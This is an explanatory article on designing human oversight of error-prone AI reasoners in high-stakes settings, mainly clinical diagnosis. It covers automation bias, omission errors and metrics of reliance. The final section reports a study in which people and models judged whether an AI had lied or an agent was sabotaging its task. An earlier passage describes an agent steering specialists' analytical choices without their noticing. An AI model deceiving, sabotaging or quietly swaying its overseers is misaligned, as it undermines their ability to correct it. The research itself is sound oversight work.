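# Designing oversight of fallible AI reasoners in high-stakes decisions

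## What it means to oversee an AI that makes mistakes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching an AI system, checking its conclusions and stepping in when one is wrong. Hospitals, police forces, banks and benefits offices now use AI systems that propose diagnoses, rate risks and recommend actions, while a person remains accountable for the outcome. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity, which an organisation has to assign to someone who is trained and has the means to intervene. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A doctor who signs every AI report unread provides no oversight by that test, even if the hospital's rules require the signature.

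An AI reasoner is an AI system that draws a conclusion from the evidence in a case and can give reasons for it, such as a language model that reads a patient's record and proposes a diagnosis. The overseer is the person who checks that conclusion and can accept, change or reject it. The definition includes the power to reject because people put in charge of automated systems often lack it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) gives the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator that used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. Ofqual set up an external advisory group that had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied.

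A decision is high-stakes when the harm from getting it wrong is large, is hard to reverse, or falls on someone who did not choose the risk. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, began using a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers used its scores to help decide whether to charge a suspect or release him to a rehabilitation programme, and the suspect had no say. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that most writing on oversight overlooks people in this position and considers only whether the judge or physician reasoned well with the AI's help. The person affected also needs room to understand and question the decision.

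### A patient with chest pain

A hypothetical case shows the difficulty an overseer faces. A 58-year-old woman arrives in an emergency department with chest pain and breathlessness. The pain sharpens when she breathes in, she has a slight fever, and her chest X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of the right lung. The hospital's AI reasoner reads her record and diagnoses pneumonia (a lung infection), citing the fever, the shadow and the pain. All three findings are real, and pneumonia is a reasonable diagnosis.

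Pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung, also fits them. It is less common, but it can kill, so the physician must not miss it. The record notes a knee operation three weeks earlier, which raises the risk of clots, but the AI's explanation omits the operation. Antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia would do nothing for a clot. The emergency physician is overseeing the AI, and she has a few minutes and other patients waiting.

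Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, describe pulmonary embolism as one of the most commonly missed diagnoses, which doctors can overlook if they stop investigating at the first plausible answer. One patient from real records had abdominal pain soon after gallbladder removal. From the history alone, their AI system gave pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.05 and gallbladder inflammation 0.89, even though the patient no longer had a gallbladder. The system reached the right diagnosis because it kept ordering tests, which raised the probability of embolism to 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a scan of the chest.

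### The ways an AI reasoner goes wrong

The simplest error is a wrong fact, such as the AI writing that the woman has had no recent surgery when she has. An overseer who thinks to check the record can catch this. People make the same mistake. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* examined background checks on customers ordering synthetic DNA. Failed searches, such as missing that a researcher had moved to another institution, made up 35% of the sampled errors both for human screeners and for an AI with a full set of tools. The human sample had only 17 errors, so the match is rough.

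An omission is harder to spot than a false statement. If the AI discusses pneumonia well but never mentions a clot, the physician has no false sentence to object to and, if they trust the AI, may assume the answer is complete. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools on questions that primary-care doctors had put to specialists, and found that omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Part of that share reflects strict marking, since the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

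Sometimes an AI reasons correctly from information that is false or out of date. Suppose the laboratory files another patient's normal clot test under the woman's name, and the AI correctly infers from it that a clot is unlikely. Checking the reasoning will not expose the error; someone has to check where the result came from. Bao and colleagues simulated this problem by replacing the decisive test results in their records with normal findings. Diagnostic accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.2%. The system's confidence also fell, and it met the threshold for acting without review in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about half when the records were intact. But roughly one in six of the diagnoses in that 4.2% was wrong.

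An AI can misjudge how confident to be, apart from any error in its answer. If it puts pneumonia at 95% when the findings justify perhaps 60%, the physician may see no reason to order a scan. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked a small language model, which a hospital could run on its own computers, to state a probability directly. It gave either 0.95 or 1.0 in more than 60% of cases, which gives an overseer little help in choosing which ones to examine. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports results from multiple-choice questions with four options, where a model's confidences in the options should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the model had supplied the answer, and to between 135%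 and 243% when the user had.

The last kind of mistake is a system-wide fault that repeats across cases. For example, an AI might give too little weight to recent surgery in every patient and so miss clots all over the hospital. Ofqual's algorithm had this kind of fault, though it was a statistical formula rather than a reasoner. It gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Asking the same AI again offers limited protection. Qiu and colleagues ran one ambiguous gallstone case five times and got the right diagnosis four times, so a majority vote corrected the error. But when they removed the imaging reports from liver cancer patients' records, repeated runs kept producing the same wrong diagnosis in several cases. An overseer who sees one patient at a time has almost no way to notice a fault that repeats across patients.

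### Why high accuracy does not settle the matter

AI reasoners are now very good at diagnosis, and a hospital that ignored them would lose a useful tool. Bao and colleagues tested several on the records of 546 emergency admissions covering 12 diseases. Agents built on language models named the recorded diagnosis in 86.1% to 91.7% of cases, and the team's own system did so in 86.5%, in a median of 2.2 seconds. Four physicians who had worked through 290 of these admissions in an earlier study got 77.6% right. An older OpenAI model was correct or close in 67% of real emergency-room cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026).

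Accuracy varies widely by diagnosis, though. In the 546 admissions, the four systems that Bao and colleagues compared found appendicitis at least 98% of the time, but they found pulmonary embolism in 71% to 92% of the patients who had it, and pneumonia in only 37% to 53%. The last two groups were small (15 and 21 patients), so the exact figures could easily shift, but they are still a reason for the physician in the chest-pain case not to rely on the system's overall accuracy for this one question. A good score in one place also doesn't guarantee a good score in another. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a sepsis-prediction model already in use in hospitals that scored 0.63 in an outside check, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

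The severity of an AI's errors matters as much as their number. In tests by Wu and colleagues, following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases with the best system and 24.6% with the worst. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than even the worst system. But the best system would still have exposed about three patients in a hundred to severe harm if doctors had treated its advice as complete.

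Falling error rates also make the remaining errors harder to catch. Psychologists have long known that people miss rare targets far more often than common ones when searching. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners both show this effect. A similar thing happens when people check a machine. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants looked for target letters in images on which a mock AI had drawn boxes. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall, but they also became more likely to accept a box drawn around the wrong letter because they had stopped looking closely at what was inside.

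Keeping a checker attentive also becomes more expensive as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work on this problem by the business scholars Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose core argument can be written as simple algebra. Suppose a careful check takes effort that the overseer values at *c*, the AI errs with probability *p*, and the employer pays a bonus *b* for each error caught. The overseer gains from checking only if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*, so the bonus must exceed *c*/*p*. That threshold is ten times *c* if the AI errs in one case in ten, and a hundred times *c* if it errs in one in a hundred. The algebra leaves out professional conscience, which certainly keeps many doctors checking, though Wharton's summary treats it as too weak to sustain attention by itself.

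Reading the AI's reasons does not solve this problem for the overseer, because the AI gives fluent reasons for both right and wrong answers. Its paragraph in favour of pneumonia would read just as well if the woman had a clot. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people who could not verify an answer accepted it more often when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards, whether or not the answer was correct.

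### What the overseer does

An overseer can have one or more of four roles. She may decide with the AI's advice, treating its answer as one more piece of evidence. She may approve, signing a decision the AI has drafted or sending it back. She may monitor many cases at once and step into a few. Or she may audit finished cases to find out where the system fails. Gaube and colleagues show how a hospital can combine these roles around an AI that looks for bleeding on head scans. A radiologist overrides a false alarm on a single patient, a clinical safety officer watches the error trends, and a governance committee restricts the tool to certain groups of patients.

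The overseer's role determines which errors they can find. The physician at the bedside can discover the knee operation, but discovering that the AI always discounts surgery requires looking across hundreds of patients. An audit will also reveal this pattern, but too late for the patients already treated. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends assigning roles by stakes, with direct human involvement for decisions above a set value or about vulnerable people and lighter monitoring for the rest. Wu and colleagues expect medicine to move from reviewing every output towards auditing, because AI systems produce more recommendations than clinicians can read.

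Approval is the oversight role most likely to become a formality. Durham's officers kept the final decision about each suspect but often followed the tool's recommendation. The EDPS paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this arrangement and advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system to treat it as if it were deciding alone.

The underlying habit is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It can lead a person to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the system raised no alarm. Researchers saw it in aviation experiments as early as 1999, when people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In later experiments, doctors' accuracy fell steeply when the advice was wrong. It is sensible to trust an adviser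 that is usually right, but the bias lies in trusting it just as much when the evidence at hand, such as a recent operation, should prompt a second look. An overseer can also trust the system too little, and Gaube and colleagues caution that human intervention sometimes introduces new mistakes.

One response is cognitive forcing, a rule or interface that makes people think before they accept advice. The hospital's software might hide the AI's answer until the physician has typed in her own diagnosis. Or it might show her a question before she approves, such as "what evidence would change your mind?", an example from *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Each version takes extra time on every case to catch an error in a few, so a hospital needs evidence that it works before imposing it on a busy department.

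To design oversight for a case like this one, the hospital starts by deciding what the oversight must achieve and how to measure it. It then decides whether the physician or the AI judges first. For each patient, the physician lists the possible explanations, looks for evidence against the leading one and weighs how common each is. The hospital adds independent checks and sets the thresholds at which someone must act. Finally, it tests the whole arrangement in use and keeps testing as the AI, the staff and the patients change.

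## What wrong AI advice does to the people who check it

On a hospital ward, nobody knows at the time which of the AI's answers are wrong, so it is hard to measure how often overseers follow bad advice. Researchers therefore deliberately introduce errors by altering or inventing the AI's advice in cases they choose. They give this advice to professionals and count how many still reach the right answer.

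*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports such a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in marked the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

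Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice included planted errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages understate the damage done by wrong advice, because half of the second group's cases still came with error-free advice. If the second group did as well as the first on that half, it named the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

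The trial had no group working without AI. Some of the 14 points must therefore come from good advice helping the first group, and it remains unknown whether the planted errors left physicians worse off than they would have been with no advice.

An earlier experiment on mammograms (breast X-rays) produced a much steeper fall. Dratsch and colleagues published it in 2023, and Sánchez reviews it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

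| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures do not apply to a screening clinic, where the effect could be larger or smaller. The experiment did not use an AI product, so it measured how radiologists respond to advice they attribute to an AI. No patient depended on the ratings. In the test, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than for any system in clinical use. A lower error rate would mean fewer bad suggestions, but it might also make radiologists more likely to follow each one, since people check a system's output less closely as it becomes more accurate.

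In a small eye-tracking study, also in Sánchez's review, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors in the test set, and ten readers are too few for a precise estimate. Still, this result is the closest to the chest-pain case, in which the AI did not mention a clot.

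An overseer may accept wrong advice for different reasons. She may not check it, she may look at evidence that would appear the same whether or not the AI was right, or she may reach the right answer herself and give it up because the AI disagrees. A hospital has to know which of these is happening, because a remedy for one does little for the others.

### Not looking

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded 36 programmers as they worked with an AI coding agent, which writes and edits code by itself. Each had six short programming tasks in Python. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement but passed the automatic checks that programmers had to run before handing in the work. The programmers had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. They fixed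 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In just six of the 71 cases, the programmer relied on the compulsory check alone. Programmers probably do so more often in ordinary work, since these participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and knew that researchers were studying them. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a defect and 5.8 when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

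The programmers' attention also seemed to lapse quickly. Two other tasks contained a defect that made the automatic checks fail, so nobody could overlook it. Programmers resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive.

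People outside a laboratory often have good reasons to check AI advice less. In interviews before the experiment, regular AI users told the same team that they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little depended on the result, or when the AI had been right several times. People who save time this way may not notice the errors that result. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions.

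An overseer who isn't checking the AI's advice needs more time, fewer cases or a stronger reason to expect an error. Teaching her better ways to check would change little until she has those.

### Looking at the wrong thing

Most of the programmers' misses had a different cause. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task didn't reveal the defect, and neither did a sensible test with a cancelled charge. A test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should have been zero.

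Dissanayake and colleagues identified where the checking failed in each of the 43 misses. In six, the programmer made no check beyond the compulsory one. In 23, the programmer made only a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five, the programmer tested for a plausible defect, but the wrong one. In another five, the programmer misread evidence of the defect that was on the screen, and in the last four, the programmer recognised the defect but failed to repair it. So in 28 of the 43 misses, the programmer made a further check that did not reveal the defect.

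Physicians ran into a similar problem in an experiment on an imaginary drug. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, showed each of 105 physicians 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The labels meant nothing, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

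At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The physicians gave 51 for patients labeled low-sensitivity and 69.5 for patients labeled high-sensitivity.

The physicians' own treatment decisions may explain the error. They gave the drug to 89% of the patients whom the AI called highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. The average physician therefore saw about three untreated patients in the first group and about 13 in the second. Three patients are too few to show how many in that group would have recovered without the drug. By following the AI, the physicians lost most of the evidence that could have proved it wrong. Vinas and colleagues consider this explanation likely but say their design cannot prove it. Enthusiasm for AI does not seem to account for the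 result, since neither physicians' general attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug.

In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice. Some of them would probably have made this mistake without any AI. *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025), the same team's earlier study with members of the public, explains that people easily come to believe that a useless treatment works when they give it often and many patients recover on their own. Because all the physicians saw the AI's labels, the experiment cannot measure how much the labels added to this tendency.

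Telling an overseer to be more careful does not solve this problem. The physician with the chest-pain patient could spend ten minutes confirming the findings the AI cited and learn almost nothing about whether the patient has a clot. She needs to know which finding would be different if the AI were wrong, and check that one.

### Doubting a correct judgment

Overseers sometimes see a problem and do not act on it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos in which more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong grade. The researchers told some of them that a fellow teacher had given the grade and told the others that an AI system had. Both groups corrected overly generous grades at similar rates, but teachers were much less likely to correct an overly harsh grade if they thought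 it came from an AI.

The work and the grade were identical, so the label alone made the difference. Megalokonomou attributes this to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. A teacher who thought the grade unfair may have concluded that it reflected a flaw she had missed. The label may also have made teachers read the work less closely, and the published summary doesn't separate the two explanations. But an AI label doesn't always increase deference. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert.

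Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, studied judgment calls with no single right answer. Fifty specialists in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) analysed a dataset and recommended whether to expand or discontinue a programme. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic, the company that ran the study. Four analytical decisions and the final recommendation each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would make the best honest case for. The specialists did not know about the coin flip.

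On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Many of them may have had no firm view beforehand, but among those who had already taken a side, the agent's lean raised the rate of switching by 53 percentage points. Both options were defensible, so this measures influence, not missed errors. Changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is reasonable, but the problem is that the argument they heard was chosen at random. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.069, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). Even so, the agent's leanings on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common one.

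Most of this was missing from the specialists' own accounts. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the AI agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An article in The Transmitter recalls a similar result from long before AI agents existed, in an experiment where researchers manipulated the listed prices of houses. The false prices swayed experienced estate agents as much as students, but the students admitted it and the estate agents largely denied it.

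This weakens the popular safeguard of asking physicians to write down why they agreed with the AI. A physician who has absorbed the AI's argument can write a persuasive note without judging the case herself. Extra time will not help someone who already had the right answer and abandoned it. Recording what she thought before she saw the AI's conclusion would at least preserve her view, and a disagreement could then lead to another test or a second opinion.

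### Rejecting good advice

An overseer can also do harm by overruling an AI that is right. In the mammogram experiment, radiologists gave a different rating in about a fifth of the cases where the AI's suggestion was correct. Of the 40 suggestions, 28 were correct, so copying them all would have scored 70%. Weighting the published averages for correct and incorrect suggestions in the same proportions gives about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The first two groups would have done better by copying every suggestion, even though almost a third were wrong, because they followed too many of the wrong suggestions and rejected too many of the correct ones.

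Physicians can also fail to use good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Half of the physicians had access to the language model GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. They did not test these explanations, so the trial supports no particular remedy.

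Warning people about AI errors is therefore risky if it only makes them more suspicious. A physician who distrusts all of the AI's advice will catch more of its mistakes but also reject much of its good advice. She needs a way to tell good advice from bad in each case, which general trust or distrust does not provide.

### What training and experience change

The trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that 20 hours of AI training is not enough to fully protect physicians from wrong advice. All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial had no untrained group for comparison and cannot prove that training does not work, though it is sometimes read that way.

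Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising. After the first three programming tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their own solutions had performed. Participants then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They aimed their checks better and were better at recognising a defect when they saw one, but they didn't check more often. In both rounds they went beyond the compulsory check in about nine cases out of ten. Practice may account for some of the improvement, and one participant said that failing a task had made him suspect a trap. Participants remained as confident as before. In an interview for Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), Vinas recommends training in critical thinking, which has reduced false beliefs about cause and effect in other research.

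Knowing the subject usually helps people catch wrong AI advice, but it doesn't fully protect them. Beginners in Python resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In the data-science test, experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, and they finished less of the task as a result. Very experienced radiologists did better than their juniors on mammograms with wrong ratings, but still got more than half of them wrong. In some studies, expertise didn't help. The Transmitter's article also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled found fewer of the difficult cancers when they used computer-aided detection. The physicians who tested the imaginary drug did no better than members of the public had done.

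Experience with AI, as distinct from knowledge of the subject, did not protect people from wrong AI advice in these experiments. Programmers who often handed work to AI agents were no better at finding silent defects than those who rarely did. Among the Greek teachers, those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or called themselves confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. An employer might well choose people like these to supervise a new system.

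Job titles and years of service are therefore a poor basis for choosing overseers. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) reports on research in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard test of telling faces apart, and their ability varied widely. Police and other users of facial recognition often rely on a person to confirm the software's match, but an average person may be worse at the task than the software. David Dobolyi, who led the research, argues that organisations should measure a reviewer's performance as they would an AI model's. The people who scored highest also agreed most with the algorithms about which faces looked alike. A reviewer who sees faces much as the software does could score well and still approve its mistakes, so a useful test would have to include matches that the software gets wrong.

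## Deciding what the oversight must achieve and measuring it

Before a hospital can judge its overseers, it has to choose a baseline for the physician and AI working together. If the baseline is the physician alone, the hospital can require that the AI never makes her decisions worse. If it is the AI alone, the hospital can require that the physician improves on the results of acting on the AI's answers directly. The same arrangement often passes one of these tests and fails the other.

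Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, use "human augmentation" to mean that a person with AI does better than the person alone. They use "human-AI synergy", which many researchers call complementarity, to mean that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. In experiments they describe on spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI's advice, while the AI alone got 73%. The advice improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but the pair was still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. With the same interface and an equally accurate AI, people classifying photographs of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with advice, which is both augmentation and synergy.

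A specialist with AI advice can also outperform the AI but do worse than the specialist alone. Suppose a specialist gets 90% of cases right alone, an AI gets 70%, and the specialist gets 80% with the AI's advice. A hospital that compared the 80% only with the AI's 70% would call it a success, although the advice made the specialist less accurate.

The person-alone test is easy to pass with a strong AI. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can pass it by following a more accurate AI every time, which raises the question of why, apart from legal and ethical reasons, the person is needed. The test is still the right minimum where the law requires a person to decide, because patients would otherwise get that person's unaided judgment. Where the hospital could let the AI decide, the AI alone is the fairer comparison. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians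 with GPT-4 barely passed the person-alone test and did much worse than GPT-4 alone.

An average can also hide harm to individual patients. If the AI's advice corrects 50 wrong diagnoses but overturns 40 correct ones, the physician's average improves, but 40 patients are worse off. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) describes a system that limits each kind of error separately. The person and the AI exchange lists of possible answers over several rounds. The first limit is on how often the AI's list leaves out a correct answer that the person already had. The second is on how often the AI's final list misses a correct answer that the person's list also missed. In experiments, tightening these limits improved people's final decisions in predictable ways. In the chest-pain case, the first limit would matter if the physician had already thought of a clot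 and might drop the idea after seeing the AI's list.

### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

To find out why a pair passes or fails, the hospital needs to know the overseer's first answer, the AI's answer, the final answer and, eventually, the correct one. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, to sort the cases where either the overseer or the AI is right at first, but not both:

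- **Rightly keeping her own answer:** she is right, the AI is wrong, and she does not change her mind.
- **Wrongly switching to the AI's answer:** she is right, the AI is wrong, and she gives up her answer.
- **Rightly switching to the AI's answer:** she is wrong, the AI is right, and she adopts its answer.
- **Wrongly keeping her own answer:** she is wrong, the AI is right, and she does not change her mind.

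Two percentages summarise these counts: how often she keeps a correct answer when the AI contradicts it, and how often she gives up a wrong answer when the AI offers the right one. A perfect overseer scores 100% on both. Von Felten and colleagues note that cases where she and the AI agree from the start can't be used to measure reliance, because she may have relied on the AI or reached the same view on her own.

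Overall accuracy combines all these outcomes, so two groups with opposite faults can get the same score. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) analysed seven clinical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. In one, clinicians used advice from a simulated AI to judge potential bleeding in endoscopy videos. In another, 21 endoscopists used a real AI tool to assess 504 video clips of colorectal lesions.

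| | Bleeding study | Colorectal study |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 73% | 77% |
| AI alone | 83% | 73% |
| Clinicians with AI | 78% | 80% |
| Rightly kept own answer | 410 | 954 |
| Wrongly kept own answer | 649 | 251 |
| Rightly switched to the AI's | 376 | 827 |
| Wrongly switched to the AI's | 75 | 540 |

The two studies' final scores are only two points apart, but the clinicians in the bleeding study were mostly too reluctant to follow the AI, while those in the colorectal study were more often too ready to follow it. A warning about automation bias might help the colorectal group but could easily make the bleeding group even more reluctant.

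The counts also explain why a pair passes or fails each test. Campagner and colleagues consider a clinician who never changes an answer that the AI shares. They prove that the pair beats the AI alone only if, when the two disagree, she rightly keeps her answer more often than she wrongly keeps it. The pair beats the clinician alone only if she rightly switches more often than she wrongly switches. The colorectal group met both conditions. The bleeding group met the condition for beating clinicians alone (376 right switches against 75 wrong ones) but not the one for beating the AI (answers rightly kept 410 times and wrongly kept 649 times). Real clinicians sometimes abandon an answer that the AI shares, which shifts the totals a little.

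Only three of the seven studies showed complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts don't fit that explanation well. In those four studies, clinicians who started with the right answer kept it 85% to 91% of the time when the AI was wrong. They fell short of the AI because, when they started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 16% to 41% of the time.

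Many experiments report measures that would miss this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI at the right times. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they changed their answers. None of these measures shows whether a person was right to agree or to change. Most of the studies also used better measures, which is why they qualified for the review. Twenty of the 22 tested lay people or online workers, so the results may not carry over to physicians.

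### How much a reviewer could add

A hospital can estimate the most that a reviewer could contribute before it designs the review. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, give the formulas. Let *H* = 1 when the person's own answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let *A* do the same for the AI. Then:

- Opportunity = P(*H* = 1, *A* = 0), the share of cases where the person is right and the AI is wrong.
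- Risk = P(*H* = 0, *A* = 1), the share of cases where the AI is right and the person is wrong.
- Ceiling = P(*A* = 1) + opportunity, the accuracy of an imaginary chooser who picks the right answer whenever the person or the AI has it.

The ceiling exceeds the better of the two by the opportunity or the risk, whichever is smaller. If the AI is more accurate, the opportunity is smaller.

In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900 and the person in 800. The person is right in 40 of the 100 cases that the AI gets wrong.

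| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Person wrong | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The opportunity is 4%, the risk is 14% and the ceiling is 94%. No reviewer reaches the ceiling, because nobody knows in advance which of two conflicting answers is right. Suppose this reviewer corrects 30 of the AI's errors but overturns 45 of its correct answers. The final number of correct answers is 900 + 30 − 45 = 885, which is 85 more than the person would get alone and 15 fewer than the AI would get alone.

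This reviewer is reasonably careful. She fixed three-quarters of the errors she could have fixed, and she accepted the AI's answer in 95 of the 140 cases where her own was wrong. But she had more chances to do harm than good, because the AI was right in 140 of the 180 cases where only one of them was right. To improve on the AI, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it, and she was right in 30 out of 75. Disagreeing with a more accurate AI is therefore a weak reason to overrule it, much weaker than knowing something it overlooked, such as a recent knee operation.

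The sum treats every mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine. If the 30 corrected errors were missed clots and the 45 overturned answers led only to unnecessary scans, most hospitals would accept the lower accuracy. The review would be worthwhile as long as a missed clot did more than one and a half times the harm of an unnecessary scan. The hospital should therefore set a separate standard for dangerous errors. For patients with chest pain, it might require that the physician and the AI together miss no more clots than the physician would miss alone.

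Small pilots cannot settle any of this. If the reviewer's overrides were equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 45 would still occur by chance about one time in ten. The same proportions in 2,000 cases would be fairly convincing. In a pilot of 100 patients, the AI would make about ten errors, and the physician would have the right answer in about four of those cases, which is too few to learn from.

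Sometimes no one ever learns the correct answer. For example, when a judge detains a defendant, no one can find out whether the defendant would have returned to court, which complicates any test of pretrial risk scores.

### What happened on nearly 4,000 items

Shi and colleagues used these measures in the largest study of its kind on tasks related to AI safety. They recruited 416 people through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and collected 35,613 judgments on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Depending on the item, participants judged whether an AI had lied, whether an AI agent was sabotaging its task, or whether a plan was safe, or they answered questions testing factual and cultural knowledge. At least three people judged each item in each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer as the human one.

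Without help, people got 62.5% of items right and Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, got 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. At least one of them was therefore right on 78.0%, which is the ceiling for the pair. The figures for Google's Gemini were similar, with people right and Gemini wrong on 13.2% of items and a ceiling of 76.6%. On the items that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, pairing people with either model gave a higher ceiling (78.1% to 79.1%) than pairing the two models with each other (74.9%).

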